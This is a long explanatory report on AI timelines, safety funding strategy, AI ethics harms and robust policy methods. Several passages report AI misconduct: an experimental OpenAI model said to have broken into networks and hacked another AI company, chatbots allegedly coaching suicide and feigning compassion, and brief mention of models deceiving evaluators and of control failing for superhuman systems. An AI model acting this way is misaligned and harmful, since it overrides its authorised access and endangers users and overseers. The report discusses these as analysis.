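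By 2035, different companies may lead the industry, China may make its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. Ord concludes that people who take later dates seriously should rely less on today's officials and company heads, consider policies that have no chance of being adopted now, and avoid predictions that would discredit them if little happened in the next few years.

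Ord's advice to the people already working on AI risk differs from his advice to governments. He suspects that they have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it, and that they neglect projects that take five years or more. The METR assessment has since made that bet look better.

Forethought's note considers how good the future would be if AI did not take over, which most discussions leave out. It compares three dates for AI that fully automates AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its two contributors each estimated the chance that humanity would avoid other disasters, such as a small group seizing nearly all power, and go on to make very good use of its future. One put the chance at 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. The other put it at 0.044 and 0.068.

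Preventing a takeover is therefore worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, so lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 does as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. Both contributors gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. One of the printed figures for 2045 should be 0.16 instead of 0.14, which narrows the gap between the two years but leaves 2035 higher.

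These estimates are very fragile. The contributors differ by a factor of four or five on how good the future is likely to be, and they admit that the same exercise on another day could easily have favoured 2027. Their distinction between kinds of resources is more reliable. Experienced researchers who can start at once may achieve more if AI comes soon, because skilled people will be scarce. Money may achieve more if AI comes in around ten years, because there will be time to build organisations and hire staff. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should focus on dates more than ten years away. Their work is useful only if AI does not take over, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later.

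### Weighing probability against usefulness

A funder can also use expected values to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. Suppose two projects cost the same. The quick one tests safeguards on current models. It does 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives before 2031, 4 if it arrives between 2031 and 2038, and 1 if it arrives later, when the models will be different and many other people will be working on the problem. The slow one trains new researchers. It does no good if transformative AI arrives before 2031, 6 units if it arrives between 2031 and 2038, and 5 if it arrives later.

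Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and his median is 2038, so his probabilities for the three periods are roughly 20%, 30% and 50%. The other two rows are illustrative, one for a person with short timelines and one for someone whose forecast is close to that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Forecast | Before 2031 | 2031–2038 | Later | Quick project | Slow project |
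|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Short timelines | 70% | 20% | 10% | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Close to the panel | 5% | 15% | 80% | 1.9 | 4.9 |

For Ord's forecast, the quick project scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 1, or 3.7. The slow project scores slightly higher, but the difference is too small to matter much. If the other two periods keep their relative weights, the quick project overtakes the slow one once the chance of arrival before 2031 exceeds about 25%. Someone who held Ord's forecast in the spring and raised that chance to 30% in November would switch to the quick project. So would someone who kept the forecast but lowered their estimate of the good that training researchers does in the middle period from 6 units to slightly less than 4. People argue far more about arrival dates than about how much good each project would do in each period, though these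 estimates can affect the choice just as much.

A funder with a large budget can split it between projects. If the good each project does grows with the square root of its funding, a funder who accepts Ord's forecast would do the most good by putting 43% into the quick project and 57% into the slow one. The person with short timelines would put 96% into the quick project, and the person close to the panel would put in 13%. Ord's preference for a mixed portfolio is sensible for a whole community or for a donor who funds hundreds of projects, but an individual can usually do only one job at a time and will do better to specialise.

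### How fast to spend a fund

Donors must also decide when to spend, because money they save this year can earn interest and pay for more work later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. Influence also fades, with a half-life of about three years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

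Research and influence together determine the world's preparedness, *S*. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives in a given year is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))), an S-shaped curve in which *S*₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance and *l* sets the steepness. Extra preparation therefore helps most when *S* is near *S*₀ and makes little difference when *S* is far below or above it. The model multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, sums the results over all future years with a small discount, and searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

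The approximate results for the years 2022–2030, as a share of the fund spent each year, were as follows.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

In every row, the funder should spend faster if arrival is early, and the difference is greatest when the problem is hard. In that case, the funder has no reason to hold anything back if time is short, but with plenty of time it should save until it can afford enough work to reach the steep part of the curve.

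Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk in 2022. For a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI arrival date of 2030, the best spending plan did 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year. For a hard problem and a median of 2050, it did less than 2% better. Spending too slowly therefore mattered much more if AGI was close than if it was distant and the problem was hard, which is a decent argument for spending faster when nobody knows the date.

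The user must supply about 40 inputs to the model, and Cook and Corlouer consider its treatment of other people's research its biggest weakness. If universities or governments solve much of the problem anyway, the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters. A rival model leads to a much lower spending rate, which stays below 5% a year even when AGI is likely to come soon, according to *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, although the essay also acknowledges that the model is incorrect. Both models support spending faster when AGI looks closer, but how much faster depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to test.

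Another drawback of saving is that the money can lose its value before it is spent. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer counted Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion among the wealth of donors sympathetic to the cause. His company, FTX, went bankrupt the following month. Today's donors could also lose much of their wealth, since it depends on AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading laboratories are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher.

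A crash of that kind would most likely come with slow progress in AI and a later arrival date. Forethought expects money to be most useful then, because there would be time to build with it. Funders who keep their savings in AI shares will therefore tend to have less money in that scenario than in one where AI arrives too soon for them to spend it. They are in effect betting on early arrival, whatever their grants are for. They can reduce this risk by moving some of the money into other investments.

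### Matching the work to the time available

The table below sorts kinds of work by how long they take to produce results. Most of the examples come from Ord and Forethought. The durations are approximate, and a talented person may be much faster.

| Time to pay off | Kinds of work |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | Plans for reducing risk with existing techniques; research by people who already know the field; safety policy inside AI companies |
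| 2–5 years | New research organisations; programmes that retrain experienced engineers and officials |
| 5–10 years | Books; PhDs; foundational research; a career in a large organisation or government |
| Over 10 years | New academic fields; outreach to school pupils; support for politicians at the start of their careers; a strong safety community in China |

Two people with the same forecast may belong in different rows of the table. A researcher at a leading AI company can affect what happens in 2027, so she should give early arrival a lot of weight in her plans. A 16-year-old almost certainly can't have an effect that soon, and should mostly plan for futures in which there is time to finish a degree.

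The risk of finishing too late is often a smaller obstacle to long projects than it seems. A book takes about five years to have its full effect, and Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving by then, so he would lose only a fifth of the expected benefit of writing one. He had previously believed AGI was too close for another book to be worth writing. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time, even allowing for the lower competition in work done now.

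Suppose that a slow project would do three times as much good as the best quick alternative if it finished in time. With a 20% chance of being too late, its expected value is 2.4 times that of the quick project. If quick work counts double because so few people are doing it, the ratio falls to 1.2. With a 70% chance of being too late, the slow project is worth slightly less than the quick one even if quick work doesn't count double, and somebody who believes the forecasts for 2027 should drop the slow project.

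## Does the case for AI ethics work depend on how capable AI is?

Safety researchers have to guess when dangerous AI will arrive, but much AI ethics work concerns harm that has already happened, and the case for preventing more of it doesn't depend on a forecast. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a facial recognition system matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, when he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge let him sue the detective, ruling that the US constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI.

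Beliefs about capability affect which problems look most urgent. Someone who thinks companies exaggerate what their systems can do will worry most about people relying on tools that fail. If the systems work as advertised, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power look more serious. If AI becomes much more capable, people may lose control of it and may have to ask whether an AI system can itself be wronged.

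### Harm from tools that fail

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that even critics of AI tend to assume it works. In a public database of more than 800 incidents, they found 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. Michigan's MIDAS program, for example, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of those flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

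Some of these tools attempted the impossible, such as inferring criminality from a person's face. Others had design faults, broke down in real use or never did what the seller claimed. Raji and colleagues point out that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so the case against selling it is simple. Ethics reviews can miss that a product doesn't work. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, mostly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely check whether it predicts who will do the job well.

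Raji and colleagues also called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well. That view was reasonable in 2022, but later events have made it outdated. The Alabama Attorney General's Office says that in July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking another AI company (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

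The older problem of facial recognition errors also persists. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that US marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman at gunpoint while she babysat four children.

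More accurate tools would not necessarily prevent such cases. According to Osorio's complaint, a match is only a lead under the department's own policy, so the detective's reliance on it did as much damage as the error. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and staff catch 80% of its mistakes, so that one case in 100 ends in a wrong decision. If a better version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but staff trust it more and catch just 10% of its mistakes, the rate of wrong decisions falls only to 0.9 in 100. An agency that also used the better version for ten times as many cases would make nine times as many wrong decisions as before.

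### Harm from tools that work

In October 2026 at least eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The alleged incidents may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. But the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

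Dangerous medical advice is a failure of the product. But the states also allege that chatbots feign compassion while preying on vulnerable people, and a chatbot that does this convincingly is more dangerous than a clumsy one. Fake sexual images are also more dangerous when they are convincing. In January 2026, 35 state attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to stop people making them with its Grok model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Both harms already exist, and more capable AI could make them worse.

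The table below sorts six ethics topics by how much each depends on a forecast.

| Topic | Evidence from present use | What more capable AI would add | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful decisions by police and public agencies | False arrests and false accusations of fraud | Fewer errors per case, but more reliance and wider use | Present use |
| Discrimination | Facial recognition that fails more often on darker-skinned women; a hospital tool whose errors mostly affect Black and poorer patients | Use in more decisions, with biases that are harder to detect | Present use |
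| Harm to chatbot users | Lawsuits over suicide, delusions and medical advice | More persuasive and more convincing companions | Both |
| Surveillance | Governments' use of spyware against opponents | Analysis of everything a government collects | Both |
| Job losses | Substantial losses in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation | Losses across most of the economy | Both, but mass unemployment is a forecast |
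| Moral status of AI systems | No agreed evidence that present systems have interests | Systems with more of the traits that might matter | Forecast, plus a theory of what matters |

The harm from surveillance depends only partly on how capable AI is. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and Poland's use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups. Neither required advanced AI. People also censor themselves when they think they might be watched, so even a poor system can discourage dissent. A capable system would remove a practical limit on surveillance, because a government would no longer need a large staff to read what it had intercepted.

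Forecasts about jobs have to cover adoption as well as capability. Present evidence can justify retraining translators, but redesigning the tax system for mass unemployment requires predicting how quickly firms will replace people with AI.

Even the value of work on present harms depends partly on when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose a programme prevents the same amount of harm each year for ten years, unless transformative AI arrives first and makes it irrelevant. If that has a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected benefit is 7.6 years' worth. If the chance is 50%, the expected benefit is only one year's worth. As in safety research, very short timelines therefore favour quick measures, such as a rule that officers must corroborate a match before an arrest. But the work might stay relevant after transformative AI arrives, because rules written for today's systems could shape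 how later ones treat people. It would then be worth more.

### Can an AI system be wronged?

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Capability is a poor guide to this. Newborn babies have moral status although they can do very little, and being better than any person at arithmetic doesn't give a calculator moral status. Many philosophers think moral status depends on the capacity for experiences such as suffering. Others think that having goals of one's own may be enough. Greater capability is better evidence of goals than of experiences, because a system that pursues a plan for weeks might count as an agent even if it feels nothing. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 therefore need not expect AI to have moral status by then.

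People who wrongly deny that AI systems can suffer could mistreat them on an enormous scale, because anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a model. The opposite mistake, believing that systems can suffer when they can't, would harm humans. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, warns that users may grant chatbots unwarranted moral standing, and that institutions may overstate the systems' independence and so obscure the human decisions behind them. A chatbot's reports of its feelings are weak evidence of whether it can suffer, since it has learned from vast amounts of human writing about feelings and its developer may profit if users grow attached to it.

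This uncertainty can justify some preparation. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists potential robot rights among the unlikely matters that deserve serious consideration. Research takes few resources, and so do precautions such as letting a model end an abusive conversation. Legal rights for AI systems would need much stronger evidence, because they would be hard to withdraw and might prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. The urgency of this topic depends more on what AI becomes than the urgency of any other topic in the table.

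### Many smaller harms or one catastrophe

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list harms that spread through a whole society, including entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions, greater inequality, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these systemic risks are far more important than catastrophic ones. Such harms arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, as factory owners used machinery in the Industrial Revolution, and can occur without a breakthrough in capability.

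The ranking also depends on how Narayanan and Kapoor assess catastrophic risk. They call a risk speculative when it may actually be zero and research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the risk of AI catastrophically defying its makers speculative. They argue that if a robot broke traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, people would take it out of service long before they trusted it with anything important.

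The July hack weakens this argument. OpenAI's model was still experimental, and it reached other companies' networks although nobody had decided to trust it with access. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that cautious adoption will not catch every dangerous system. People who still doubt that AI would seek power have good reason to move resources towards AI's present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that such doubts strengthen the case for spending on poverty, global health and climate change, so AI ethics would have to compete with those causes for resources.

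Kasirzadeh connects the two kinds of harm. In what she calls the *decisive* path to existential catastrophe, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt disaster. In the *accumulative* path, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs and fake media have destroyed public trust. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments struggling with unrest at home cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

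If Kasirzadeh is right, people who care mainly about human survival should also support work on labour, privacy and misinformation. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that the harms of existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity.

One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. But the speed at which Covid spread is not evidence that nobody could recover from such a crisis. Kasirzadeh also accepts that accumulating risks are complex and proposes to track them with simulations and early-warning signals. Until researchers have built and tested these, it will be hard to say which present harms weaken society most, and advocates could describe almost any harm as a step towards collapse.

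Narayanan and Kapoor think the harms on their list are unlikely to be existential. They also note that Kasirzadeh's account relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas their own concern is ordinary commercial use. Their view is the safer foundation for ethics work. Russell's bankruptcy was a serious wrong whether or not it made civilisation more fragile, and a programme presented as a way to prevent extinction will lose support if people stop believing in that danger.

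### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics think warnings about extinction take attention from people AI is harming now. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) say the critics fear "deferred justice", in which society puts off fairness until it has dealt with speculative dangers.

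Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Another read about immediate risks and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how great their impact would be.

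The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms. The P-value, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, is the chance of a result at least as large as the one shown if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P-value |
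|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the drop in perceived impact in the second study supports the critics, and it is not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The third study is a better test because it had more participants, and each rated every kind of outcome instead of just one. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in the second study is unlikely. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

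The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could rate every danger highly without giving anything up, whereas a foundation that funds one project has less money for another. Reading five headlines is also a weak imitation of years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and support for AI policies, but their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. The experiments do not show how legislators set their agendas or how funders divide their budgets.

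There is less evidence about institutions, and it is harder to interpret. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that the country's new AI Safety Institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. In February 2025, The Independent reported, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A public body can evidently drop an ethics topic, but the explanations quoted in Fortune (2025) have little to do with extinction. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the change as a way to unleash AI and grow the economy, and the institute's chair insisted that it had focused on security from the start.

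*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions some critics' claim that talk of existential risk drove the surge of investment in AI. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. In research, neither AI safety nor AI ethics has obviously crowded out the other. Roytburg and Miller examined 12 major conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. These counts leave out preprints and don't measure how funding was divided.

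Campaigning on near-term harms may win more public support for AI governance in general than campaigning on existential risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

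### Joint work and competing budgets

Some of the rivalry comes from dividing the subject into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separate four questions that these labels mix together: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme. The two labels make it easy to overlook that a current system can have very long-lasting effects, for instance by entrenching inequality or changing what people expect of privacy.

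They also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not assume that it was coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now, which a survey about dates could not settle.

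Sætra and Danaher recommend ordinary risk management. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its business may not survive. Competent executives do both, responding to each risk in proportion to its likelihood and impact, and they may tolerate some risks for now. The comparison is helpful, but governments, universities and donors have no single board that can settle disputes over one budget, as a company does. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge this objection and accept that overemphasizing extinction would be a real problem if regulators' attention is scarce. They also doubt that a shared table of risks would satisfy critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, who says that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies".

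Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety rarely engage with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% did not engage substantively with the other field. Only 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 mainly attacked the other side. Much of this is probably ordinary specialisation, since a paper on biased hospital software has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI. Still, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both fields worry about opaque models, results that others cannot reproduce and weak governance, so they could share some of the work, though few researchers currently do. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

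State prosecutors have been quicker to combine the two. The October lawsuits accuse OpenAI of harming teenagers and of creating AI agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Alabama is investigating the July hack under its consumer protection law. A single investigation into how a company tests its products can serve both purposes.

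Other work does compete for funding. A funder who can pay for only one project may have to choose between an audit of benefit-fraud software and research on models that deceive their evaluators, and a forecast of AI capabilities should influence that choice. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) would put accountability ahead of debates about AGI, though they say they take long-term risks seriously.

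Present harms compete less for legislators' time than they seem to, because many are already illegal. Osorio is relying on the constitution, and the states are relying on consumer protection laws they also used against social media companies. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state. Enforcing such laws takes lawyers and investigators, but leaves legislators free to work on dangers that existing law does not cover.

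## Which policies hold up across different capability forecasts?

Legislators can act without agreeing on a forecast if they can find policies that work acceptably under every forecast. Decision researchers call a policy *robust* if it does acceptably well in many plausible futures, even if it is the best choice in none. The test for a *no-regret* policy is stricter, because it must be worth adopting whichever forecast proves right. Several groups have looked for AI policies of both kinds, and their lists overlap considerably. However, they have mostly relied on judgement rather than calculation, and their proposals look weakest in the futures where AI advances fastest.

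### Starting from the plan instead of the forecast

Policy analysts usually start with a best estimate of the future and then recommend the policy that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe two ways this goes wrong when people dispute the estimate. The parties may argue about projections and never get to solutions, or they may settle on one projection and adopt a plan that fails when events turn out differently. Robust Decision Making, a method used at the RAND Corporation, starts from the plan instead. It has four steps:

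1. The people responsible for the decision set out their goals, the policies they are considering and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how each policy performs under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. The analysts look for the conditions that separate the futures in which a policy succeeds from those in which it fails.
4. The decision-makers compare ways of dealing with those conditions, revise the policy and test it again.

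In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water. It had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and the agency counted it as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200. Three conditions explained the failures, but only when they occurred together: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less rainwater reaching the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than the agency expected.

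The agency could cut the failures to about 30 without changing any of its immediate investments, by checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand and taking further measures if the gap passed a set limit. It also decided to recycle more water and store more from wet years, which brought the failures down to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped to win support even from people who doubted climate change. Those people could accept the plan without accepting the climate forecast. A government would likewise want an AI policy that people can support even if they doubt its forecast of AI capabilities.

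The same steps work for an AI example. Suppose a government wants a public institute to test powerful models before release. The plan succeeds if the institute is running when a dangerous capability arrives and developers let it test their models. The capability might arrive after 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, staffing the institute might take 3, 4 or 6 years, and developers might cooperate or refuse. This gives 24 futures, and the plan fails in 16. Developers refuse in 12 of those, and in the other four they cooperate but the institute opens too late.

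A law that requires developers to give access would cut the failures to eight, all due to slow staffing. If the government also hired outside testers who could start within a year, no failures would remain. A second test of the plan should then add a factor the first left out, such as whether ministers act on a bad result. Including the possibility that they don't gives 48 futures, and even the improved plan fails in 24 of them.

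These counts depend on which arrival dates the analyst chose, so they are not probabilities. Adding more late dates would make the original plan look better. The test is useful because it shows which assumptions a plan depends on, and sometimes these are not the ones people have been arguing about. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation. An analyst who tests AI policies should also vary what governments might do after a serious accident.

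### How far researchers have applied the method to AI

*Rebooting AI Governance*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends methods of this kind for AI, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. Computed results are much rarer than recommendations. The clearest example is Sytsma's *Managing AI's Economic Future* (2025), which tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. The model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people do, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out. It varies how fast each kind advances, how much it raises productivity and how much different tasks depend on one another.

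All of the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality. Whether governments should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads on its own. Many packages achieved moderate growth, but transformative growth required much more specific policies and technological conditions. A government may therefore be able to find a policy that holds up across capability forecasts only if its goal is modest.

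Sytsma measured income growth and inequality but not accidents, misuse or loss of control. A policy package could therefore do well in every simulated future and still make a catastrophe more likely.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, studied three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation alone, and these can be combined in more than two billion ways. A search program looked for good combinations, scoring each by how much it reduced the harm, how little it cost and how much the public wanted it. The program selected only a few cheap and popular measures when the three goals had equal weight, but many when reducing harm counted most.

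Barnett and colleagues measure "harm reduction" by having a language model rate short stories before and after another model rewrites them to include the policies. They tuned the ratings to match those of ordinary people, so the ratings measure how serious a harm seems. The team estimated the costs themselves and agreed only moderately. All the stories are set about five years ahead, and the search does not vary how capable AI becomes. It can therefore show whether a combination of policies still does well when the user's priorities change, but not when the capability forecast changes.

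*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) keeps a university's published rules fixed, supposes that AI becomes more capable step by step, and records the first step at which the rules no longer give a complete answer. A government could test its own laws the same way. But the method examines only documents, so it cannot show whether officials would follow the rules.

Most other exercises use scenarios and discussion. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures without giving their probabilities. The office reports that departments across government used its previous scenarios to stress-test policies. At RAND, Girven and his colleagues have run 52 two-hour crisis games, in which officials, researchers and company leaders respond to events involving AGI. Players can discover, for example, that nobody knows whom to call, but the games do not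 measure how often a policy would succeed.

Computed results are scarce partly because Robust Decision Making needs a model that connects policies to outcomes. Hydrologists can model how rain fills an aquifer, but nobody has a comparable model of how a whistleblower law changes the chance that a company releases a dangerous system. The method allows analysts to try several rival models, though someone would have to build them first.

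### Four searches for robust policies

In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, tested more than forty policy options against five futures: a plateau in AI progress, domination by a few large companies, a US–Chinese arms race, international cooperation after a serious incident, and a "takeoff" in which AI automates its own development. Evaluators rated each option for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the futures. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each option and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious risks in a particular future.

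CFG marks six of the twenty as very urgent. It wants Europe to create a unified capital market, hire AI experts into government at near-industry pay, and speed up permits for computing centres. The other three are AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure, research that makes models harder to misuse, and basic research on AI safety.

CFG's method is easy to follow, but its advice on using the list fits less easily with the idea of a robust option. CFG warns governments not to pick individual measures, because many depend on one another. For instance, a proposed "CERN for AI", a jointly run public laboratory, would need the new computing centres. CFG itself rates the political tractability of a unified capital market as low. An option that holds up across AI forecasts may still fail if it depends on several governments carrying out difficult reforms.

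In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions prove wrong. They favour *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. This includes preparing before anything goes wrong, for example for the sudden spread of a dangerous capability after a theft or an open release. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

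- Protecting society's foundations, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building technical and institutional capacity, through research on risks, transparency requirements, government expertise, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- Direct safeguards, including early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
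- Measures that spread power over AI, such as competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret". They recommend the fourth only cautiously, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined their main opponents, from the AI Futures Project, to publish *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In the paper, the two sides agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe, that independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and that the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also agreed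 that governments should build technical expertise and that nobody should give present AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.

Both camps wanted more research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, but they still disagreed about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expected other forms of control to limit the harm if alignment failed. Their opponents agreed about weaker systems, but expected those controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

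The forecast that both camps shared has not held up. They thought that AI able to do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project thought it might well arrive before 2028. Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by the time of the new forecast Claude had settled a long-standing mathematical problem. The recommendations still hold because they did not depend on the forecast. Both camps warned that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and wanted information about capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly, a recommendation that now looks more urgent.

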